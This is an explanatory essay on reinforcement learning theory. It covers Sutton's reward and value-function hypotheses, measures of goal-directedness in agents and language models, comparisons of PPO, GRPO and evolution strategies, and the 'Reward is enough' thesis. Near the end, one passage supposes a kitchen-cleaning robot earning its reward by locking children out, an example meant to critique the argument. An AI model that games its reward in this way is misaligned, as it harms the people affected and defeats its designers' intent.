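Shaping can make an agent's wants hard to distinguish from its expectations. Wiewiora (2011) compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with higher value estimates for states with a higher potential. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for many common ways of choosing actions they behave indistinguishably. We couldn't tell from behaviour alone whether the runner gets a reward for becoming faster or expected from the start that being fast would lead to reward.

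### Form and meaning

Abel and Ho argue that a reward of 7 means nothing apart from a ranking. If so, two different rewards can mean the same thing. They describe shaping as changing a goal's form while preserving its meaning, just as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by the dog" can describe the same event.

The way a goal is expressed can still matter to whoever uses it. Eating out less and cooking at home more are roughly the same goal, but the second is easier to plan for, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

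On this account, many rewards can express the same goal, just as synonyms express the same meaning, and this isn't a problem. The reward of 0 is different because it makes every route optimal, including the commuter's, so it doesn't express the preference for getting to the station.

How freely we can choose a reward depends on how much of a ranking it has to reproduce. If it only has to make one policy optimal, many rewards will work. In Bowling and colleagues' theorem, the reward must rank every finite history and every gamble over histories, which determines it up to multiplication by a positive number. Even shaping can change a goal defined by such a ranking. The runner's shaping rewards add 9 points to a history that stops just after the runner gets fast, but nothing to one that stops after the runner gets slow again.

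### Starting from the goal

The +1 and −1 construction shows that any behaviour fits some reward. Sutton's hypothesis is about goals, so the construction proves it only if a goal is nothing more than a behaviour.

Bowling and colleagues reject the view that a goal is a policy. Their rankings of histories don't refer to an environment, so the agent still has to work out how to bring about the histories it prefers. If a goal were a policy, they argue, there would be little left to compute beyond carrying out the policy or restating it. For example, to write a reward that gives +1 for each move a chess champion would make, someone would need to know the champion's move in every position, and would already have solved the problem that the reward was meant to set.

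Treating goals as rankings gives the hypothesis some content, because some rankings, such as those shown by the choices in Allais's lotteries, have no reward. But it doesn't exclude the pointless rewards. Histories include actions, so "do whatever this table prescribes" is a preference over histories and satisfies all five axioms. An observer therefore can't use the theorem to decide whether the robot at the wall has a strange goal or a broken sensor.

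### When a goal is the simpler explanation

Sutton's view that a system has a goal when it is useful to see it as having one comes from Dennett, who distinguished several ways to explain what a system does. In the physical stance, we predict its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and predict its behaviour from its beliefs and desires.

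*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For the neural network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, a mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

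This suggests requiring a reward to be much simpler than the policy it explains. The reward of +1 and −1 fails this requirement because it contains the entire policy. Orseau and colleagues make the idea precise by comparing two explanations of a system's behaviour. The system may be a "device", which follows rules that link inputs to outputs, or an "agent", which pursues a goal and sometimes makes mistakes. They start with even odds and use Bayes' rule to update them according to how well each explanation predicts the observed actions. In the general version of their method, each extra bit in a description halves its initial weight. A goal that takes 20 bits to describe therefore starts with an advantage of 2¹⁰, or about a thousand to one, over a table of rules that takes 30.

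They tried a simpler version on a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons. Each candidate agent had one of the balloons as its goal. Each candidate device's next move depended on its previous move and the contents of the square in front. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 in favour of a device.

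The classification depends on which explanations the method compares. On one path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The method classified it as an agent if agents could change their goals, but as a device if they couldn't. When the triangle turned at every wall it met, the method classified it as a device, but none of the four candidate goals was to avoid walls.

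A deeper difficulty is that "much simpler" has no meaning until we choose a language for descriptions and decide how to count computation. "Run a planning program with the goal of winning at Go" is itself a short rule for choosing moves. As Orseau and colleagues note, if only the length of a description counts, we can redescribe any agent as a device by adding the planning program, which increases the length by a fixed amount. Counting computing time as well heavily penalises that redescription, but if agents' planning time is not counted, almost everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest handicapping the agents.

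### Testing goals by their predictions

We can also apply Dennett's idea by asking how much a goal helps us predict behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a score. Its example is a mouse that can smell whether cheese is to its left or its right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.

To predict the mouse, they assume that it wants cheese and is otherwise as random as possible, and they choose the level of competence that fits best. Here the best prediction is an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese. They score predictions by the average logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse actually does, and subtract the score for guessing at random:

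$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. Doubling the utility of cheese changes neither score. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be accidental.

The score handles both trivial rewards. A reward of 0 predicts only random behaviour, so it never predicts better than guessing. The reward of +1 and −1 would give every deterministic policy the maximum score, but MacDermott and colleagues can exclude it by considering only utilities that depend on the state of the world, not on the agent's actions. For the same reason, they say it would not be very insightful to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

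Economists make the idea of utility testable in a similar way. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases fits a well-behaved utility function if and only if it meets a consistency condition. Suppose a shopper buys three pears when pears cost $2 and apples cost $1, then buys three apples when the prices are reversed. Each time, the shopper could have bought three of the other fruit for half the money. If the shopper always prefers more fruit to less, no utility function over fruit alone can explain both purchases. A utility function that also depended on prices could explain them as a taste for expensive fruit.

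A goal can predict an agent's behaviour well in one environment and still be the wrong goal. MacDermott and colleagues studied agents that were rewarded for reaching any square in a target region of a grid. As the region grew, the agents' scores for the true reward fell, because it became easier to reach the region by accident. But the agents always went to the nearest target squares, so a utility function that valued only those squares still predicted their behaviour well. An experimenter could tell the two goals apart by blocking the nearest squares and seeing whether the agents went to the others.

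Even experiments like this have limits. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves bounds on what an observer can infer when an agent's internal model differs from the real environment or when conditions change. An agent that stays away from the remaining target squares may not want them, or may not know they are there.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask how we could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from that of winning it within a certain number of minutes, or a mouse's desire for cheese from its desire to stave off hunger. They are right that the answer depends on which goals we choose to compare. But once we have chosen them, we can test which one predicts behaviour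 better. If we offer the mouse bread, "wants cheese" and "wants to stave off hunger" make different predictions, and one of them will be wrong.

Evidence could also come from sources other than behaviour. Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, ties agency to how a system learned. A program trained by reinforcement learning learns to exploit the effects of its outputs on what it will encounter later, while one trained on labelled examples learns only to give better individual answers. On Butlin's account, two chess programs could therefore make identical moves even though only one is an agent.

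### A language model and a useless key

Tests of goals in language models have to separate a lack of effort from a lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, first measured how well a model did each part of a task, then calculated how well it could do the whole task if it used those skills fully:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{best result with its skills} - \text{random result}}$$

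A model scores 0.5 if it builds a 16.5 cm tower of blocks when random choices would build one of 15 cm and its skills would allow 18 cm. Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All eight measured the blocks fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues asked whether one goal could explain a model's behaviour across different situations. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through grids described in text to reach a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

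The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

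These results count against the claim that the model's only goal was to reach the square. A defender could add a small reward for keys. That could be legitimate, because a reward for keys inferred from the first set of grids would predict the preference the researchers found in the second set for the route with a key. Adding a new reward after every surprise would be cheating.

A wrong move can also come from a wrong belief. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed map. This suggests that the model often pursued the right goal with a poor map. But the experiment doesn't establish that the model relied on this map, because its moves fitted the real grid slightly better overall than the reconstructed one, and altering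 its internal activity did not reliably change its moves.

A utility can also predict one kind of choice without governing other behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven language models' choices between pairs of outcomes. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, but the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. Predicting more choices of the same kind is a weaker test of a utility than predicting behaviour in a new kind of situation.

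### What could refute the hypothesis

Nothing an agent does could refute the claim that every behaviour maximises some reward. Bowling and colleagues instead claim that a reward can express every goal, which a critic could refute by finding a goal that violates one of their axioms but that we would still consider reasonable after reflection. A good candidate is the goal of a parent who would rather toss a coin to decide which child gets a concert ticket than give it to either child outright.

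An experiment alone can't settle such a case, because a defender can dismiss the parent's preference as irrational or count the coin toss as part of the outcome. But if an outcome can include anything about how it came about, hardly any preference will violate the axioms, and the hypothesis will again rule out almost nothing.

Experiments can refute a claim that a particular system maximises a particular reward. The researcher has to specify the reward, the system's beliefs and the allowance for mistakes, then change the situation and see whether the reward still predicts behaviour better than a rival explanation does. The experiment with the useless key was a test of this kind. Sutton's suggestion that people are complicated reward maximisers can't yet be tested this way, because he hasn't specified the reward.

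## Must an efficient agent estimate values?

Once someone has specified a reward, an agent still has to find a policy that earns a lot of it. According to Sutton's value function hypothesis, every efficient way of doing this over many steps depends on estimates of future reward. The first argument for the hypothesis is that these estimates save a lot of work.

### From a million policies to forty numbers

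An agent usually can't find the best policy by trying them all, because there are too many. With 20 states and two actions in each, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 deterministic policies, and every additional state doubles the number.

The Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, makes this search unnecessary. Let $q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Then

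$$q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a')\right]$$

where $R$ is the next reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over chance. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. In the two-state example from Sutton's tutorial, action 1 in state A earns 10 points and leaves the agent in A, where the best action is worth 133.77. With a discount factor of 0.9, action 1 is worth 10 + 0.9 × 133.77 = 130.39. The agent doesn't have to consider the endless series of later steps separately, because the 133.77 already includes them.

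An agent that knows how its environment works can find these values by value iteration. It starts with arbitrary guesses and repeatedly replaces each one with the right-hand side of the equation. In the 20-state problem, one sweep updates 40 state–action pairs. If the discount factor is 0.9, each sweep reduces the largest error by at least a tenth, so 100 sweeps, or 4,000 updates, reduce it to less than 0.003% of its initial size.

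An agent can also use values to improve its policy. Suppose the agent in the two-state example always takes action 1. State A is then worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, and state B is worth about 137. Taking action 2 once in A and then returning to the old policy is worth about 106, so the agent should switch to action 2 in A. By the policy improvement theorem, an agent that switches to the highest-valued action in every state gets a policy at least as good in every state, and better in at least one unless the old policy was already optimal. Here, one round of switching produces the optimal policy. Sutton notes that alternating between evaluating a policy and improving it always reaches an optimal policy in a finite number of rounds, "usually very few".

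But the comparison with a million policies is a little unfair, since no sensible alternative involves trying them all. An agent can improve a policy in small steps without estimating values. The hypothesis therefore depends on whether methods that don't estimate values need much more computation or experience than methods that do.

### Learning a guess from a guess

Value iteration requires the probability of every outcome, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't know. Temporal-difference learning estimates values from experience instead. After moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ and receiving reward $R$, the agent makes the update

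$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[R + \gamma V(s') - V(s)]$$

where the step size $\alpha$ controls how far the estimate moves. Suppose a player thinks it has a 0.5 chance of winning, and after the next move it thinks the chance is 0.8. With no reward yet, no discounting and a step size of 0.1, the estimate for the earlier position becomes 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.53.

This gives an agent feedback long before it reaches its goal. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton gave the example of a chess player who captures a piece. The capture raises the player's expectation of winning, and this increase immediately reinforces the move that led to the capture. He thinks progress towards a distant goal, such as building a successful company over ten years, can similarly reward the steps along the way.

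*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) provided the first formal results about these methods. In one example, a forecaster predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a temporal-difference method can immediately raise the prediction for days like Monday, while a conventional method has to store the week's forecasts and wait for Saturday. For sequences of up to $M$ steps, updating at each step can require as little as $1/M$ of the memory and peak computing speed that the conventional method needs.

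Temporal-difference learning can also make better use of experience. Suppose a player reaches an unfamiliar position, then a familiar one from which it has won only 10% of its games, and then wins by luck. A method that uses only the result would rate the unfamiliar position as good. Temporal-difference learning moves its estimate for that position towards 10%, which is probably closer to the truth. But if the estimate for the familiar position is wrong, the error spreads to the unfamiliar one.

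The classic success of value estimation was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM between 1992 and 1995. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, far too many for a table of values, so Tesauro used a neural network to estimate the chance of winning from each position. The network started with random settings and learned by playing millions of games against itself. To choose a move, the program searched a short way ahead and compared the resulting positions. According to Sutton's tutorial, TD-Gammon was the best backgammon player in the world after six weeks.

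TD-Gammon shows that learned values can be extremely useful, but one success can't show that every efficient method needs them. An agent can also use values without temporal-difference learning. Sutton told Patel that AlphaGo learned from the final outcomes of games instead of from changes in its own predictions.

### When estimates are inaccurate

The guarantees for value iteration and policy improvement assume that the agent can store a separate value for every state and action. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this quickly becomes impossible as the number of variables describing a state grows, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. In *On Learning with Imperfect Representations*, Kalyanakrishnan and Stone (2011) surveyed 20 applications of reinforcement learning, from helicopter control to epilepsy treatment. Eleven had continuous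 states, and seven of the other nine also relied on approximation.

An approximate value function can be accurate and still lead to bad choices. If two actions are worth 10 and 9, estimates of 9.4 and 9.6 are close but rank the wrong action first. Estimates of 50 and 3 are far off but rank the actions correctly, so an agent can act optimally without a good approximation of the optimal values, as Kalyanakrishnan and Stone point out. This weakens the case for putting most of the effort into predicting returns accurately.

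Hidden information also makes it harder to estimate values. If two places look identical to a robot but require different actions, a single value for what the robot sees will not distinguish them. Kalyanakrishnan and Stone cite work by Glickman and Sycara, who used evolution to train a small network with memory to navigate mazes in which the agent could observe very little. The network chose actions directly and performed very well.

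### Improving a policy directly

Evolutionary search selects policies only by their overall score and does not use information about what happened within each attempt. If a tic-tac-toe player wins, the win counts in favour of its whole policy, including moves it would have made in positions that never came up.

Policy gradient methods make more use of each attempt. They calculate how a small change to each of the policy's parameters would affect the probability of the actions the agent took, then make successful actions more likely. The basic formula is

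$$\text{gradient} = \mathbb{E}\left[(Z-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

where $y$ is what the agent did, $Z$ is its return, $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability of $y$ under a policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction that increases this probability fastest. The baseline $b$ is a number to compare the return with. In the original version, REINFORCE, $b$ can be 0, so the agent needs no value estimates at all.

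A baseline of 0 makes learning noisy. Suppose a policy goes left or right with equal probability, and left earns 11 points while right earns 10. With the usual way of setting the probability, each left turn pushes the policy's single parameter towards left by 5.5, and each right turn pushes it towards right by 5. The average push is 0.25 towards left, which is correct, but the agent needs many attempts to detect it among the much larger pushes in both directions. With a baseline of 10.5, every attempt pushes the parameter towards left by exactly 0.25.

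The helpful baseline of 10.5 is the policy's average return, which is its value. Many policy gradient methods therefore train a second network, called a critic, to estimate values. The standard such method for language models is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The state is the prompt and the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the reward usually comes only at the end. The critic estimates the eventual reward from each point in the text, so its estimates can show which steps improved the answer.

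### Eight answers to one question

In 2024, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the critic. The language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the method compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

The result $A_i$ is the answer's advantage. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 point each, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The advantage is 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58 for each wrong one.

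Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a correct answer contains a mistake that the model later corrected, training makes the mistake more likely along with the rest of the answer. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

GRPO became popular partly because critics use a lot of memory and are hard to train well. *GRPO-λ* (2025) notes that developers often start a critic from a reward model, which wasn't trained to predict the returns of the policy it has to evaluate.

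### Is the group's average a value estimate?

The value of a prompt under a policy is the average reward of the answers the policy would write. The mean reward of eight such answers estimates this value, and *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes it as an approximation of the value function. The estimate is rough, typically off by about 0.15 if the model's true chance of a correct answer is 0.25.

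In *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined how much this roughness matters by comparing baselines of 0, the group mean and the prompt's true value. In the version of GRPO they analysed most closely, each answer's baseline is the mean of the other answers, which in the group of eight is 1/7 for a correct answer and 2/7 for a wrong one. They proved that with large groups, this method does essentially as well as one that uses the true value. The extra error from using a sample shrinks with the square of the group size, so doubling the group cuts it to a quarter.

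This is a strong result about the prompt, but even the ideal method in the comparison uses no information about the value of a half-written answer. A critic that could detect when a proof had gone wrong might still do better.

In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue that training without a critic uses more information about value than the group mean contains. Networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards through a calculation to find how each part affected the result. If a model's outputs varied smoothly, the signal passed back to each step would on average equal the value gradient, the rate at which the expected return changes as the state changes. Real models choose discrete tokens, which interrupts this signal. But later tokens also depend on earlier ones through attention, which lets a model draw on previous text, so some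 of the signal gets through.

This may help explain why GRPO works, but a gradient doesn't give you the value, just as a road's slope doesn't give you its altitude. The signal also exists only during training, so the model can't use it when generating text.

Whether GRPO is a counterexample therefore depends on how we read the hypothesis. The weak reading is that an efficient method only has to estimate an expected return at some point. This rules out very little, because GRPO does it, and so does anyone who tests two policies ten times each and compares the averages. The strong reading is that an efficient method has to learn or compute a function that gives the value of many different states, including those the agent meets on the way to its goal. The strong reading is closer to Sutton's wording, which refers to value functions. GRPO doesn't satisfy the strong reading, because it estimates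 one number for each prompt and then discards it.

### Training with and without a critic

If GRPO is efficient, the strong reading is false. Recent comparisons suggest that whether it is efficient depends on the task and on which resource is scarce.

de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Without Critics?*, tested PPO and several methods without critics on five standard control tasks, with ten runs of a million steps for each setting. PPO did substantially better on four of the tasks. The exception was CartPole, a short task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal learns to run, none of the methods without a critic succeeded unless the researchers discounted later rewards. The comparison was not entirely even, though. PPO used a different discount factor and learned from shorter stretches of experience, and the groups for GRPO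 mixed episodes that may have had little in common.

A larger study kept more of the training the same. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The runs varied in batch size, the number of attempts the agent makes before each update. The language models solved maths problems or did tasks on a computer's command line, with up to 64 turns per task.

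| Task | Small batches | Large batches |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Best PPO version ahead by 1.9–2.7 points (4 or 16 attempts) | GRPO level or ahead (1,024 or 4,096 attempts) |
| Command line | PPO ahead by up to 5.9 points (128 or 512 attempts) | All methods within 0.6 points (2,048 attempts) |

They explain this pattern by the direction of each update. A critic makes updates less noisy, but if it is inaccurate, it can also make them point in slightly the wrong direction on average. Let $c$ measure how well a method's average update matches the ideal direction, with 1 as a perfect match, and let $\nu$ measure its noise. With a batch of $B$ attempts, the expected match is approximately

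$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, while GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 100 attempts, PPO's updates match the ideal direction better (0.57 versus 0.30). With 10,000 attempts, GRPO's updates match it better (0.95 versus 0.80). The two methods match it equally well at 1,500 attempts. Larger batches reduce noise but can't correct a critic's systematic errors.

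When episodes were longer, the critic remained an advantage up to larger batch sizes. In Pendulum, where the agent controls a swinging rod, GRPO needed a batch size of 4 to overtake the version of PPO that relied most on its critic's predictions when episodes had 5 steps. It needed 65,536 when they had 200. In the 200-step version of HalfCheetah, two of the three PPO versions were still ahead of GRPO at the largest batch size.

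The critic seems to have helped mainly by providing a baseline. In the control tasks, Wei and colleagues also tried a version of PPO that subtracted the critic's estimate from the actual return but never substituted a prediction for a later outcome. Its scores were within 0.004 of those of the PPO version that relied least on such predictions. This supports using value estimates, but not the idea that an efficient agent must learn one estimate from another.

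Their language-model results may overstate what an ordinary critic can do. The researchers trained the critics in advance and gave them information the policy didn't have, such as the reference answer to a maths problem or the tests for a command-line task. For the command-line tasks, they also trained each method only once per batch size.

Whether these results refute the hypothesis depends on what "efficient" means. In the command-line tasks, a version of PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. But at 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computing. The critic let PPO learn from less experience, but when experience was plentiful, training the critic took more computing than it saved. A defender of the hypothesis can't dismiss these tasks as single decisions, like the golf swing, because the model could respond to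 the result of each command.

### Evolution with billions of parameters

An evolution strategy goes further than GRPO by ignoring individual actions altogether. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied one to language models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they made 30 versions of a model by adding random noise $\varepsilon_n$ to all its parameters. They scored each version's answers, then standardised the scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If $Z_n$ is the standardised score of version $n$, the update is

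$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{30}\sum_{n=1}^{30} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

Each round shifts the model towards changes that scored above average and away from those that scored below. Researchers had expected this method to be hopeless for such large models because their parameters can change in so many directions. Earlier studies had used 10,000 or more versions per round even for networks with only millions of parameters.

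The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. These are some of the percentages of puzzles solved:

| Model | Before training | PPO | Best GRPO version | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
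| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy performed best with all seven models tested. It used the same settings throughout, while the researchers tuned PPO and GRPO for each experiment. They also report that it needed fewer samples, so this result challenges the hypothesis even if "efficient" means learning from little experience.

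Still, Countdown is only one kind of puzzle, and the environment gives the model no new information while it writes. Zhou and colleagues note that such an answer can count as a single action, so Sutton's defenders could set Countdown aside, as they could the golf swing. A comparison on long command-line tasks would be a better test because they give a critic more intermediate steps to evaluate.

To work well, both GRPO and this evolution strategy also depend on an agent being able to attempt the same problem many times from the same starting point, as a language model can with a prompt. Someone starting a company can't repeatedly return to the first day and average the results. The strong reading is therefore more plausible for agents that learn during a single continuous life, which interest Sutton most, than for language models that train on repeatable tasks.

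### What a stored value hides

Even where value estimates help, a stored value combines what an agent wants with what it expects. A 10% chance of 10 points and a guaranteed 1 point both have a value of 1. If the agent stores only the value, it can't tell which one it expects, and it can't easily adjust when what it wants changes.

Psychologists study this problem in animals through reward devaluation. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the experimenters let the rat eat that food until it is full, or pair the food with illness so that the rat dislikes it. They then return the rat to the lever and measure how much it presses when no food arrives. If it presses less from the start, it must be combining its knowledge of what the lever does with its new attitude to the food. Moderately trained rats often press less, but rats trained for longer may keep pressing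 out of habit.

An agent that relies on a stored value behaves like the rat with the habit. Suppose food is worth 10 points and arrives one step after pressing. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing has a value of 9. If the food becomes worthless, the stored value stays at 9 until the agent presses again. With a step size of 0.1, the value falls to 8.1 after one press and to about 3.1 after ten.

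The computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed a partial solution in 1993, the successor representation. Instead of storing only values, the agent learns $M(s,s')$, the expected number of future visits to state $s'$ if it starts in $s$ and follows its current policy, with later visits discounted. It stores the reward $r(s')$ for each state separately and calculates values when it needs them:

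$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,r(s')$$

The agent can learn $M$ by temporal-difference learning if it treats each visit to a state as a reward. In the lever example, the food is one step away, so the expected discounted number of visits to it is 0.9 and the value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. When the reward for food changes to 0, the calculated value becomes 0 without another press.

This works because the lever still leads to the same place. If the experimenters connect the lever to a different food, the predicted visits will be wrong until the agent learns the new connection. The predictions are also correct only if the agent keeps following its old policy. Suppose a room on the left has two boxes, worth 10 and 6 points, and a room on the right has one box worth 4. The agent can open only one box, and has learned to go left and open the box worth 10. If that box becomes worthless, the successor representation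 gives the left room a value of 0, because it predicts that the agent will open the same box as before. The agent therefore goes right for 4 points, although it could have gone left and opened the other box for 6.

An agent can avoid this mistake by keeping a full model of what its actions do and recalculating the best plan whenever its rewards change. This still fits Sutton's hypothesis, which allows an agent to compute values instead of learning them. But planning takes time, and in a large environment the agent can't consider every sequence of actions, so it may need stored estimates to decide where to stop looking ahead.

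## Is maximising reward enough to produce intelligence?

*Reward is enough* claims that an agent can't succeed in collecting reward in a complex world without most of the abilities we call intelligence. The claim applies whether or not the agent estimates values.

### A squirrel, a kitchen robot and a pile of pebbles

The paper's first example is a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. The squirrel needs perception to pick out good nuts, motor control to gather them, planning to choose where to bury them, and memory to find them again. It also needs some social intelligence to keep other squirrels from stealing the nuts, for example by bluffing about where they are buried.

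Another example is a robot whose reward measures how clean a kitchen is, perhaps as judged by a person who inspects it occasionally. The robot has to tell clean plates from dirty ones despite glare and clutter. Understanding language would help it predict a mess from a conversation about tonight's dinner party, and social skill would help it encourage young children to make less mess.

Silver and his co-authors think this explains more than giving each ability its own goal. Saying that an animal's vision serves to classify objects doesn't explain why the animal should distinguish crocodiles from logs. Reward supplies the reason and determines how much each mistake matters. A standard image classifier counts every error equally, but mistaking a crocodile for a log is worse for a swimming animal than for a walking one.

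Judging agents by reward also changes what counts as good social behaviour. In rock-paper-scissors, the Nash equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, which breaks even on average against anyone. If an opponent plays rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time, always playing paper wins half the games and loses only a quarter. A reward maximiser would play paper for as long as the opponent kept this habit.

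Generalisation doesn't need a separate goal either. An animal that eats fruit may find a new tree every day, and may also face an injury or a drought. To keep getting reward, it has to apply what it has already learned to new conditions.

On this account, the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust to the choice of reward signal". To maximise its reward, an agent that gets 1 point for every round pebble it collects might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, drive vehicles, quarry rock and eventually found a pebble-collecting corporation.

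The best evidence in the paper comes from games. Go researchers had studied openings, shapes, tactics and endgames as separate problems, and had trouble combining the results. AlphaZero learned all of these skills together from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

### Naming the peak and climbing it

Sutton said in the AIhub interview that reward is enough to specify the problem but not to provide the solution. A footnote in *Reward is enough* similarly distinguishes two meanings of "mountain climbing": the problem of getting up a peak, and the ropes and pitons people use to do it.

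The paper's hypothesis leaves open how the agent works. The paper also conjectures that powerful agents that learn by trial and error will, in practice, develop general intelligence in rich environments. Only experiments can settle this conjecture, whereas the hypothesis is close to a matter of logic.

The logical argument is that if an agent needs a certain ability to earn a high reward in some environment, then any agent that earns a high reward there has that ability. The argument is valid, but its premise is harder to establish than the examples suggest, because there is often another way to get the reward. A squirrel that could smell buried nuts would need less memory. The robot could keep the kitchen clean by locking children out, without using language or tact. A designer who wants the robot to talk to children has to make sure that talking to them earns more reward than locking them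 out. The designer therefore has to think about the ability in advance, which a single simple reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

### From a useful ability to a learned one

A learner may never discover an ability, even if it is the only way to earn a high reward. Suppose a robot gets a reward only when it asks a shopkeeper for a key in a proper ten-word sentence. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word strings. If a million of them would work, a robot choosing words at random would need about 10²⁴ attempts, which would take about 30 million years at a billion attempts per second.

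Learning is much easier if part of the ability earns part of the reward. If the shopkeeper responds to the single word "key", a robot that says random words will say it about once in 1,000 tries, and can then learn to add "blue" or "please". So the environment has to both require language and provide a series of small improvements that lead to it, each useful by itself.

*Reward is enough* states that an agent able to keep improving its reward must eventually acquire any ability its environment repeatedly requires. But a real learner can get stuck where every small change lowers its reward, even though a large change would raise it.

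Some abilities must also be present before learning starts. A newborn gazelle may need to run from a lion before it has learned anything about them. Silver and his co-authors accept that such knowledge must be innate, supplied by evolution in animals and by designers in machines. They can still explain the gazelle's innate knowledge by reward if they treat reproductive success as the reward that evolution maximises. But evolution works on whole populations over many generations, so its success is weak evidence of what one machine can learn in one training run.

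Human skills raise a similar problem. Patel described to Sutton the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic. The hunter has to make bait, find the seal and prepare the meat without poisoning anyone, so young hunters copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but considered such copying a small addition to trial-and-error learning and prediction. The 2021 hypothesis can accommodate copying, because the elders are part of the environment and an agent can earn more reward by watching them. But the environment is then rich partly because other people have already made the discoveries.

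Lecture slides from McGill University on *Reward is enough* suggest the alternative title "Interaction + Goals are enough". According to the slides, the natural world is rich enough for the hypothesis, but most environments in reinforcement learning research "are definitely NOT rich enough". A chess program's success at chess and its failure to learn language are therefore both weak evidence about whether the hypothesis is true.

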